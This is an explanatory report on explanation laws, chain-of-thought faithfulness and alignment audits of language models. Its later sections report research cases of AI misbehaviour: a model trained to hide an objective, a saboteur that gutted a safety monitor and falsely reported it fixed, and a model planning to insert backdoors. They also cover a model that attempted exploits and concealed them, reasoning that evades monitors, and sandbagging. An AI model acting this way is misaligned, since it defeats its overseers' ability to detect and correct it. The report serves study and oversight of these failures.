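| Outside evaluation before release | Qualified evaluators with adequate access, with two exceptions | Access to the model's internals and chains of thought, "as appropriate" |
| Outside study after release | Free access to the model, and to its chains of thought if available | How many evaluators and how the developer selects them |
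| Developer's use of chains of thought | No specific duty | Monitoring hidden ones, filtering unfaithful ones from training data, reporting that they have become harder to read |
| Interpretability | No specific duty | The word does not appear |

*Model organisms* are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can study it. As with the other methods in the first row, researchers can do this by studying behaviour alone. The chapter comes closest to interpretability when it lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk.

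A *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace, is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. The Code's glossary suggests that developers can support the validity of an evaluation with reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'". This is one suggestion among many, and developers don't have to prove that the traces are representative. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, models wrote readable reasons that left out a factor that had changed the decision.

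The Code's rules on outside evaluators are stricter than the Act. A developer must use outside evaluators unless its model qualifies for the exemption described above or it cannot find anyone suitable. A developer that cannot find anyone must have searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must count the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations.

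Adequate access can include activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, and gradients, which measure how small changes inside the network would affect its output. This clause could ease the access problem that Orgad and colleagues describe. But the developer can argue that a test of behaviour doesn't need such access, and may cite the risk that the model will leak. An evaluator who wanted to search the network for a hidden objective would have to persuade the developer that internal access was appropriate.

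The Code gives evaluators more protection after release. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This could let researchers publish an unwelcome result about a model's propensities, even if the developer did not request the study.

### Three US state laws

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, mainly covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, as well as summaries of the risks from models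 that developers use internally.

SB 53 covers some of the behaviour that alignment auditors look for. Developers' frameworks must address the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to undermine their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the law does not prescribe a method for detecting deception, so a developer could rely entirely on monitoring what the model does. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore need some evidence to claim that it had ruled out hidden objectives, and would take less legal risk by describing only its behavioural tests.

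New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the Californian law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. These developers can describe behavioural tests in their published safety plans and satisfy the law without studying their models' internals.

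Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These need not be alignment audits. If the auditor's job is to check that a developer followed its own safety plan, they can read records and interview staff without testing the model. A developer that committed only to behavioural tests in its plan would pass by showing that it had run them. The audit would examine the model's objective only if the plan or the auditor's instructions required it.

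| Law | Who receives what | Would behavioural tests be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | The AI Office can request documentation; companies building on the model learn its capabilities and limits | Yes |
| Article 55 and the Code | The AI Office receives a detailed report on each model; the public may get a summary | Probably, for now |
| SB 53 | The public gets a safety framework and a report on each new model; a state office gets incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Yes |
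| RAISE Act | The public gets a safety plan; a state office gets incident reports | Yes |
| SB 315 | An independent auditor examines the developer each year | Yes, if the auditor checks only compliance with a plan that relies on them |

### How interpretability could help

In January 2025, before the Code was final, Sharkey and colleagues described how understanding model internals could help developers meet their duties under Article 55. Evaluators could use it to choose better adversarial tests, improve the extra training that brings out a model's dangerous capabilities, or check for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. The final Code requires developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging, but the techniques it mentions do not include interpretability.

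The other opportunity is incident reporting. Under the Code, a developer must investigate a serious incident and eventually submit a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. This is the closest the Code comes to a duty to explain why a model did something. Suppose a model working as an office assistant copies its own files to an outside server. The developer could report the instructions the model received, the tools it had and the safeguard that failed. That might satisfy the Code without explaining why the model copied the files.

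Sharkey and colleagues suggest that researchers could look inside the model to find which features of the input led to such an incident. They could then construct similar inputs to see what else triggered the behaviour, and build a monitor to detect it. Developers can log a model's inputs and internal states, so they may have much better evidence than investigators of accidents in other industries.

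The review also proposes that mechanistic research could make it easier to give people the explanations the GDPR entitles them to. If so, work on the internals of the most capable models would eventually improve explanations for users, the reverse of the spillover from lenders' compliance budgets considered earlier.

### Why the rules do not name a method

Sharkey and colleagues observe that rules for advanced AI rarely specify a concrete use for mechanistic understanding. They say its role in governance is uncertain largely because of unsolved technical problems. Interpretability had produced few tools that made leading models safer in practice, and its methods did not yet outperform simpler black-box methods. Orgad and colleagues cite a later benchmark in which prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability methods for steering language models.

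Regulators would also struggle to judge interpretability results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods made them impossible to compare. The field has no agreed procedure for checking such claims, so someone deciding whether to deploy a model cannot certify them.

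The problem is easier to see in *activation patching*, a common way to find out which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Researchers run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that changes its answer. They then repeat the corrupted run, but give one component the activation it had in the normal run. The component's score is:

Δ(*k*) = *F*(corrupted run with component *k* restored) − *F*(corrupted run)

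*F* measures how strongly the model favours the original answer, so a high score suggests that component *k* matters. But researchers must choose both the corrupted prompts and the measure. Suppose restoring one component raises the probability of the right answer from 95% to 99.9% on one prompt, while restoring another raises it from 50% to 73% on a different prompt. The second component looks more important if researchers compare probabilities, but the first does if they compare log-odds, another common scale, because restoring it raises the log-odds by about 4, compared with about 1 for the second.

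Both calculations are legitimate, as are different choices of comparison group in a credit notice. A law that required a mechanistic explanation without specifying the method would let developers choose the more reassuring result. A law that named a technique might oblige them to keep using it after researchers had found a better one.

The Code instead requires state-of-the-art methods without naming one. It defines *state of the art* as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If interpretability became the most reliable way to detect a dangerous objective, the Code could require it without being amended. A major improvement in evaluation methods can already be a reason for a developer to update its report on a released model.

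### Whether behavioural tests are enough

A developer can make a good case today for relying on behavioural tests. Every method the Code gives as an example can be applied without studying a model's internals, access to those internals is conditional, and interpretability has not clearly outperformed the alternatives. A regulator who rejected a careful set of behavioural tests would have to identify a better method that the developer had ignored.

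Such tests still have limits. Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 deployments and observes no sabotage. If the model sabotaged a fraction *p* of its tasks, the probability of observing no sabotage in the tests would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With *p* at 0.02%, that probability is about 14%, so the developer could not confidently rule out a rate that would produce 200 cases in a million real tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, but a model that recognised the tests could pass them all and still sabotage real tasks.

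More varied and realistic tests reduce both problems but do not eliminate them. Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. This may be true, but the Code requires acceptable risk, which is a lower standard than full proof. The Code also requires a safety margin for the limits of evaluations, which a developer could provide by restricting access to the model instead of learning more about its objective.

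A developer may have to investigate a model's tendencies but can comply without studying its internals, because an alignment audit may be entirely behavioural. The Code requires developers to assess the risk that a capable model could evade human control, and testing whether the model deceives people or resists correction is an obvious way to do so. Article 55 and the Code therefore give developers a reason to pay for some audits of a model's objectives, but much less reason to pay for mechanistic interpretability.

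It is harder to know how much extra auditing the rules cause. Anthropic audited and then released Claude Opus 4 before the Code appeared in July 2025. The most safety-conscious developers may have continued such work without a legal duty, so the rules probably make more difference to developers that would otherwise have stopped at capability tests. Even for Anthropic, a duty to report results would make it harder to abandon audits when a competitor was about to release a model.

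### Enforcement so far

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission can request information, access models and recall them. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

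The Commission made its first requests for information in August 2026. It can make a request without having found a violation, and a company can answer with documents it already has. A request does not settle whether behavioural tests are adequate, or whether "state of the art" includes any form of interpretability.

If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model to check compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* shows that the Office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel, and that the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. These experts could ask for the internal access that the Code leaves to the developer's judgement, and test whether the developer's conclusions about the model are correct.

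Without technical experts, the AI Office could check that a developer's report contained every required heading but would have difficulty telling whether the developer had tested for the wrong things. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and asked the Commission to change its hiring rules to compete for technical talent.

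## When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can write a clear, polite explanation of any decision at almost no cost. A bank could give the model an application, tell it the application was refused, and send the applicant whatever paragraph it wrote. The paragraph would probably be concise and plain enough for the GDPR. It might also cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is all that Article 86 of the AI Act mentions.

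Accuracy is the harder requirement. US notices must give the factors the lender actually considered, and the GDPR calls for an account of the procedure "actually applied", so it matters whether the model's text reflects the computation behind the decision.

### Where the text comes from

If the language model makes the decision itself, it may first write a chain of thought. Each piece of text it produces depends on everything before it, so the written reasoning can influence the answer. But the model also processes the application directly as it writes the answer, so something in the application can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

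A bank could instead ask the language model for a rationale after the decision, when the text can no longer influence the result. A model explaining its own earlier answer has the same application as input and may name the right factors, but nothing guarantees that it will. If a separate scoring model made the decision, the language model may have only the application and its general knowledge of credit to base its explanation on.

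A bank can also compute feature attributions for the scoring model's decision, with a program such as SHAP, and have a language model turn them into a letter. The letter can then be traced to the decision, but the attributions may misrepresent the scoring model, and the language model may misreport the attributions. The bank can easily check for the second error by comparing the letter with the attributions.

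### What a chain of thought leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influences their answers. They used prompts with added features that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but that the written reasoning did not mention them.

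Anthropic extended this in 2025 to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. They then measured how often the model acknowledged the hint:

Acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers the hint changed

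Young reports that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) instead describes the 25% as a low that applied to some types of hint. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so detail is not a reliable sign of honesty. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

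Both of those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

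The exact figures depend on the classification method. Young reports that three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. But the rates vary much more between models, and a lender could not assume that a model it had not tested was near the top.

Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but a keyword search can't establish that, and final answers may omit things simply because they are shorter. The lower figure matters more for an explanation duty, because a rejected applicant would normally see the answer but not the reasoning.

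Some researchers think these tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a model might follow every step it wrote down and leave out only the hint that first led it to the answer. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, but it would not help a US lender much, because a notice may not omit a principal reason.

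A lender that let a language model decide applications would therefore need to find out what influences the model's decisions, probably by changing one input at a time and running it again. Researchers who study hidden influences on models use much the same method, so here a notice requirement could lead lenders to fund methods that alignment auditors also need. The lender can avoid the expense by leaving the decision to a conventional scoring model and using the language model only to write the letter.

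### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

AI developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. The reasoning does not have to be fully faithful for this, since it may leave out some influences and still reveal that a model is planning to break a rule. Researchers call its usefulness for detecting misbehaviour *monitorability*.

Monitorability can get worse as models improve. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI said that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though its evidence came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to try to evade them. It had seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning in unrelated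 text, and found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore behave better overall while giving its developer less warning of misbehavior.

Several safety experts were more worried about the precedent, Fortune (2026) reported. Astra uses *looped transformers*, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing any text. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

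An applicant would not notice any of this, because a model with unreadable reasoning can still write an excellent letter. The EU's Code of Practice also does not require developers to keep chains of thought readable.

### Turning attributions into letters

In most research on credit explanations written by language models, a conventional scoring model still makes the decision. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two such scoring models on about 39,000 loans with 24 inputs each. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank the inputs that mattered for individual borrowers.

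When the researchers supplied the correct ranking, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, a wrong feature name. Without the ranking, the models saw the borrower's data and the predicted risk and had to name the four most important inputs. They got between 6% and 23% of them right on average. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would get 17% right on average.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the best average to 52% for the simpler scoring model and 38% for the more complex one. A bank that asked a language model to guess the reasons would still send many applicants the wrong reasons. The language models may have been relying on general ideas about credit, which would explain why their answers could look sensible but have so little to do with the scoring model.

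Geng and colleagues asked only for lists of factor names. A letter also has to say what the factors mean, and more errors appear at that stage. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write explanations of unfavourable decisions in lending, employment and education. They gave each model the person's data and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. Another language model then extracted the claims from each explanation for the researchers to compare with the original information. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

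They scored three kinds of accuracy: whether the explanation gave the person's data correctly, whether it said correctly that a factor had helped or hurt, and whether it put the factors in the right order. These are the results for 100 refused loans from a German dataset:

| Model | Data correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
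| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Some facts in this dataset, such as having no checking account, sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly. Across all the datasets, 86% of the errors about direction presented something favourable as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements *plausible falsehoods*. In a US notice, such a statement would be a false reason, even if every number in the letter were right.

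The models' input caused part of the problem. The researchers gave them the three largest attributions, whether those factors had helped or hurt the person. In a third of the student cases, all three had helped, and two of the models described these strengths as risks. One told students who had never failed a class that their records showed past challenges. A lender could reduce such errors by supplying only the factors that counted against the applicant.

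GPT-4o mini made more errors for women than for men. It tended to name checking-account status as the main factor in a loan refusal, whatever the attributions showed. That answer was right more often for men, so the model identified the main factor correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. Withholding the applicant's sex does not reliably prevent such gaps, because the error depends on other data that differ between the groups. The two most expensive models had no significant gaps in accuracy. The cheapest models make the most mistakes, so a lender that sends a great many letters has to weigh accuracy against cost.

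Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined one bad explanation. An applicant who earned $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring model put the risk of default at 94%. The explanation, written by a small language model (2.7 billion parameters), gave the applicant's age, income, housing and business plans as reasons for the high risk. According to the attributions, age, income and business plans had all lowered the risk. The explanation omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the risk by far the most.

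This is a single case from a weak model, so it does not show how often such failures occur. The more useful contribution is a set of three automatic checks. They test whether every factor in the text was among those supplied, whether its direction matches its attribution, and whether the text includes the largest factor. These checks would have stopped the letter in this case, and Pratama and Tseng recommend sending a standard template whenever a letter fails.

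A letter could pass all three and still mislead. In the same system, the scoring model relied heavily on a loan grade that already reflected the applicant's borrowing history. The attributions therefore gave past defaults almost no weight, although defaults had affected the decision through the grade. A letter that reported these attributions accurately would mention the grade but not tell the applicant that an old default had contributed to it.

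These checks are cheap, and a lender worried about enforcement has good reason to buy them. But they only compare the written reasons with the attributions, so the lender learns nothing new about the scoring model.

### What readers like

Readers seem to prefer model-written explanations. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite earlier work by David Martens and others, who turned SHAP values into short stories and found that both lay readers and experts preferred the stories and understood them better. Pratama and Tseng cite similar findings about reader preference but conclude that a wrong story does more harm than a wrong table, because people are more likely to believe it.

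The 2026 credit studies measured accuracy by comparing outputs with attributions and did not measure applicant satisfaction. A company that judged its letters only by customer satisfaction could choose a model whose explanations are convincing but wrong.

### True reasons that do not help

Even a letter with no mistakes may give the applicant bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for US public housing who have assets above the limit and own a suitable home. Either fact alone bars them. A language model correctly explains that their assets are too high, but if the family reduced their assets and applied again, the authority would reject them because of the home.

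The study tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, covering US benefits and access to computer systems. Because the rules were exact, a program could work out every set of facts that was enough to cause a refusal. Call each of these sets *R*, and the changeable facts that an explanation mentions *C*. Changing those facts can reverse the decision only if:

*C* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every *R*

The explanation must include at least one fact from every set. The housing case has two sets, {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that includes only assets misses the second.

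When a request had failed for several reasons, the most capable models' explanations passed this test 92–99% of the time, while the smallest models' passed 23–70% of the time. Pass rates fell as the number of reasons grew, and the most capable models averaged 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped nearly all the weaker models. The test is lenient, because an explanation counts as useful if any change to the facts it mentions would work. When Arunkumar V had 13 models write to the applicant and then applied the exact changes they proposed, between 8% and 56% of the explanations led to approval.

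Ordinary accuracy checks missed the problem. Language models acting as judges rated 84–89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so, and their ratings barely predicted whether an explanation would help. One judge, GPT-6 Luna, did much better when the researcher asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Given one explanation that passed the test and one that failed, it would rate the one that passed higher about 97% of the time.

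The housing case also shows why a faithful explanation is hard to define. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several standard measures. *Sufficiency* measures whether the stated reasons would produce the result by themselves, and *comprehensiveness* measures whether removing them changes the result. The family's explanation passes the first test because high assets alone are enough for a refusal, but it fails the second because removing them changes nothing.

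Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is correct in general, and that the choice must depend on the explanation's purpose. They read US law as requiring credit notices to be faithful to the model, but find that a notice's purpose and form settle only some of the choices involved in measuring faithfulness. Comprehensiveness seems the better test if the aim is to show applicants what to improve, while sufficiency may be enough if the aim is to show that the lender had a lawful reason. The rule that a US notice must include every principal reason gives applicants some protection against the family's problem.

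### Records of what an agent did

Decisions are harder to explain when a language model works as an *agent*, taking a series of actions with software tools. Suppose a bank's agent retrieves an applicant's credit report, reads their bank statements, runs a scoring program and recommends refusal, and a loan officer accepts the recommendation. An attribution for the score would cover only one of those steps.

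In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that companies will probably comply with explanation rules by reconstructing an AI agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes, rather than by presenting its chain of thought. They consider stated reasoning an unreliable audit record. They also point out that the AI Act's transparency and oversight rules are easier to apply to one automated decision than to an agent that makes hundreds of linked decisions. Their paper is a review, and they did not test whether regulators or applicants would find these reconstructions adequate.

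The argument is strong for factual mistakes. If the agent retrieved the report of someone with a similar name, its reasoning might discuss that person's debts sensibly, but the record would show which report it had opened. The record would also show whether the officer approved the refusal before or after the agent finished its checks, which an applicant might need to know to challenge the decision.

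A log is less informative about how the model weighed what it read. In the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, where a sentence about religion changed a loan decision, a log would have contained that sentence and the rest of the application, but it would not have shown that the sentence mattered. If the bank had saved the complete input and the version of the model, someone could remove the sentence and run the case again to see whether the decision changed. An alignment auditor could use the same logs to look for patterns across thousands of cases, such as an agent skipping checks when no officer will review its work.

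Such records may contain trade secrets or other people's data, and Syed and colleagues note that the industry has no standard format for them. They are also far too long to send to an applicant under a law that requires concise information. The bank would still need a short letter and might well ask a language model to write it, but it could check each factual claim against the log before sending the letter.

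## An audit for a hidden objective

A lender can check a refusal letter against its scoring model's output, but an alignment auditor usually has no known answer to check a finding against. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model an objective, trained it not to disclose that objective, and asked four teams to find out what it was. The researchers knew the answer, so they could tell whether each team was right.

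### Training the model

Reward models, which score responses during training, make systematic errors that a language model can learn to exploit. If a reward model gives recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, for example, the language model may start adding chocolate where it does not belong. Marks and colleagues wanted a model whose objective was to exploit such errors in general.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and repeats it on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote. At this point the model had information about the errors, but nobody had rewarded it for exploiting them.

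In the next stage, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them by how many of the relevant errors they exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring responses to the two lowest. Marks and colleagues had instead used example responses and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores its responses receive.

Both groups left five errors out of this stage. The model had read about these five, but training never rewarded it for exploiting them. If it had only learned separate habits, such as adding chocolate, its behaviour on the five should not have changed. In the replication, the model exploited them more often too. This is the main reason to think the model had acquired an objective rather than just a collection of habits.

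Finally, the researchers trained the model not to disclose the objective. An automated interrogator tried to get the model to describe it, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that did not reveal it. Before this stage, when a user asked the replicated model why it had given a figure both as 3.5% and as odds of 1 to 28, it correctly attributed this to errors in reward models. Afterwards, it called the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". The second answer is plausible as an explanation to a user, but it omits the cause.

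### What the four teams found

Three of the four teams identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) contrast that team with a successful one that had the model's weights and training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The unsuccessful team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure does not show which it needed. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

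Some behavioural tests worked because the researchers had trained the model to conceal the objective only in its replies as an assistant, not in other kinds of text. An auditor could therefore look for the objective by asking the model to write the user's next message. "Sometimes its simulated user will just totally spill the beans," Marks told VentureBeat in *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. An auditor could also start a paragraph about an assistant that behaved strangely and let the model complete the explanation.

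These methods rarely worked on any one attempt. In the original experiment, 1.2% of samples written as the user revealed information about the errors, as did 11.4% of those completing a paragraph about the assistant. But an auditor can easily repeat them. At 1.2%, a hundred independent samples would have about a 70% chance of including at least one revealing answer. Both methods almost always failed on the replicated model, however, so an auditor cannot count on them.

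Searching the training data was more direct. An auditor who noticed the chocolate could search for passages about chocolate and reward models, and might find an invented document explaining the connection. This advantage was partly an artefact of the experiment, because training data probably would not contain documents describing an objective that arose by accident.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

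Auditors with access to a model's internals can also use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that helps them interpret a larger one. It addresses a problem that Sharkey and colleagues describe: a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so an auditor who sees that it is active cannot tell which of them activated it.

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. The activations for each piece of text form a list of numbers, *x*. They then train the autoencoder to convert *x* into a longer list of *features*, *f*, and to reconstruct the original numbers from it:

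*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given text. Each column of *D* is the pattern of activations that one feature represents. Researchers fix its length at one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns to compensate.

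Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features:

| Feature | Pattern across the two neurons |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) |

The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations exactly by setting A to 3 and B to 4, for a total of 7. It could also do so by setting only C to 5, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. This total is only 5, so the penalty favours C. If C represents voting and A represents cookery, the autoencoder has separated two subjects that both activate the first neuron. Real autoencoders do this with thousands of neurons and many more features.

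The features have no names at this point, so researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and propose a label, such as "film recommendations". They can then test the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues measured each feature's activity at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, added it up over many prompts and examined the 20 most active features. One was active when the model added an unnecessary decimal, recommended a film, encouraged someone to vote or quoted a country's population in brackets. It was also active on the invented documents about reward models. These behaviours have little in common except the hidden objective, so the feature would be a valuable clue.

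An auditor could still have misread the feature, because in the original Llama model it was mainly active on technical subjects, including chemistry and machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew the answer before they looked, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. Encouragingly, they used a ready-made autoencoder, whereas the one in the original audit had been trained partly on the invented documents.

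Because they released the model, others could examine it. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post, compared the features active when the model concealed its objective with those active when it confessed. The difference appeared in separately released datasets when the analysis covered only the assistant's responses, but not in averages over the entire conversation. Some features associated with concealment also reflected language patterns the model had before the deceptive training.

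### Automated auditors

A human team can play the same game only once, because afterward it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, the agent solved Marks and colleagues' game 13% of the time. It often settled on an early idea and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

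Interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning that game. AuditBench, a larger test, gave a different result. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

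| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the model's reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

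The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Attempts to make the model more honest were harmful because the altered model often reported faults it did not have, which misled the agent.

Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. They made a clear difference with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where the agent got ideas for questions from features about AI governance and its success rose from 1 attempt in 16 to 8. But with each of two tools based on generated prompts, the agent succeeded 15 times out of 16 on the same model. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to the format of programming problems, which was closely related to the model's habit of cheating on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the habit.

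The two results do not necessarily conflict. AuditBench did not let the agent search training data, and its autoencoder had not been trained on the documents that created the hidden behaviours. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned a behaviour from documents and received the weaker of two types of concealment training, and 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger type. Nobody knows which kind of model is the better guide to an objective that arises by accident, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for a commercial model.

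### Audits before release

Anthropic has used these methods on models it intended to release. Developers publish a *system card* with a model to describe the model's tests and risks. An auditing agent found some of the behaviour described in the card for Claude 4, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's analysis of Claude's internal activations during a 2025 safety audit among the relatively few uses of interpretability with a concrete, tested benefit.

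A successful audit in a research game does not show that pre-release audits work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual procedure. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

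He classified all five correctly. In one conversation, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the monitor's lists of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour, so the program ran but no longer detected either. The model reported the problem as fixed.

The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always noted the other two's sabotage when summarizing individual conversations, but it lost these observations when it combined thousands of them. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages harder to interpret. Bowman succeeded by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

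The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so this was an easier test than the one Marks and colleagues set. Bowman still missed some evidence. When someone later gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed" to complete, it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

The agent that generated the conversations was a version of Petri, which Anthropic has released to the public. Anthropic advises users to give Petri specific instructions, because current models are not very good at inventing test strategies from scratch. Petri is therefore better at investigating a suspicion than at finding a problem nobody has thought of. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* still described such evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

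Internal analysis can catch what these conversations miss. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic found signs of concealment inside the model, which had attempted exploits and planned a clean-up to avoid detection. In 7.6% of interactions, the analysis also indicated that the model had recognised a test without saying so. A developer that read only the replies would not know which results to distrust. But such findings depend on researchers labelling the internal features correctly.

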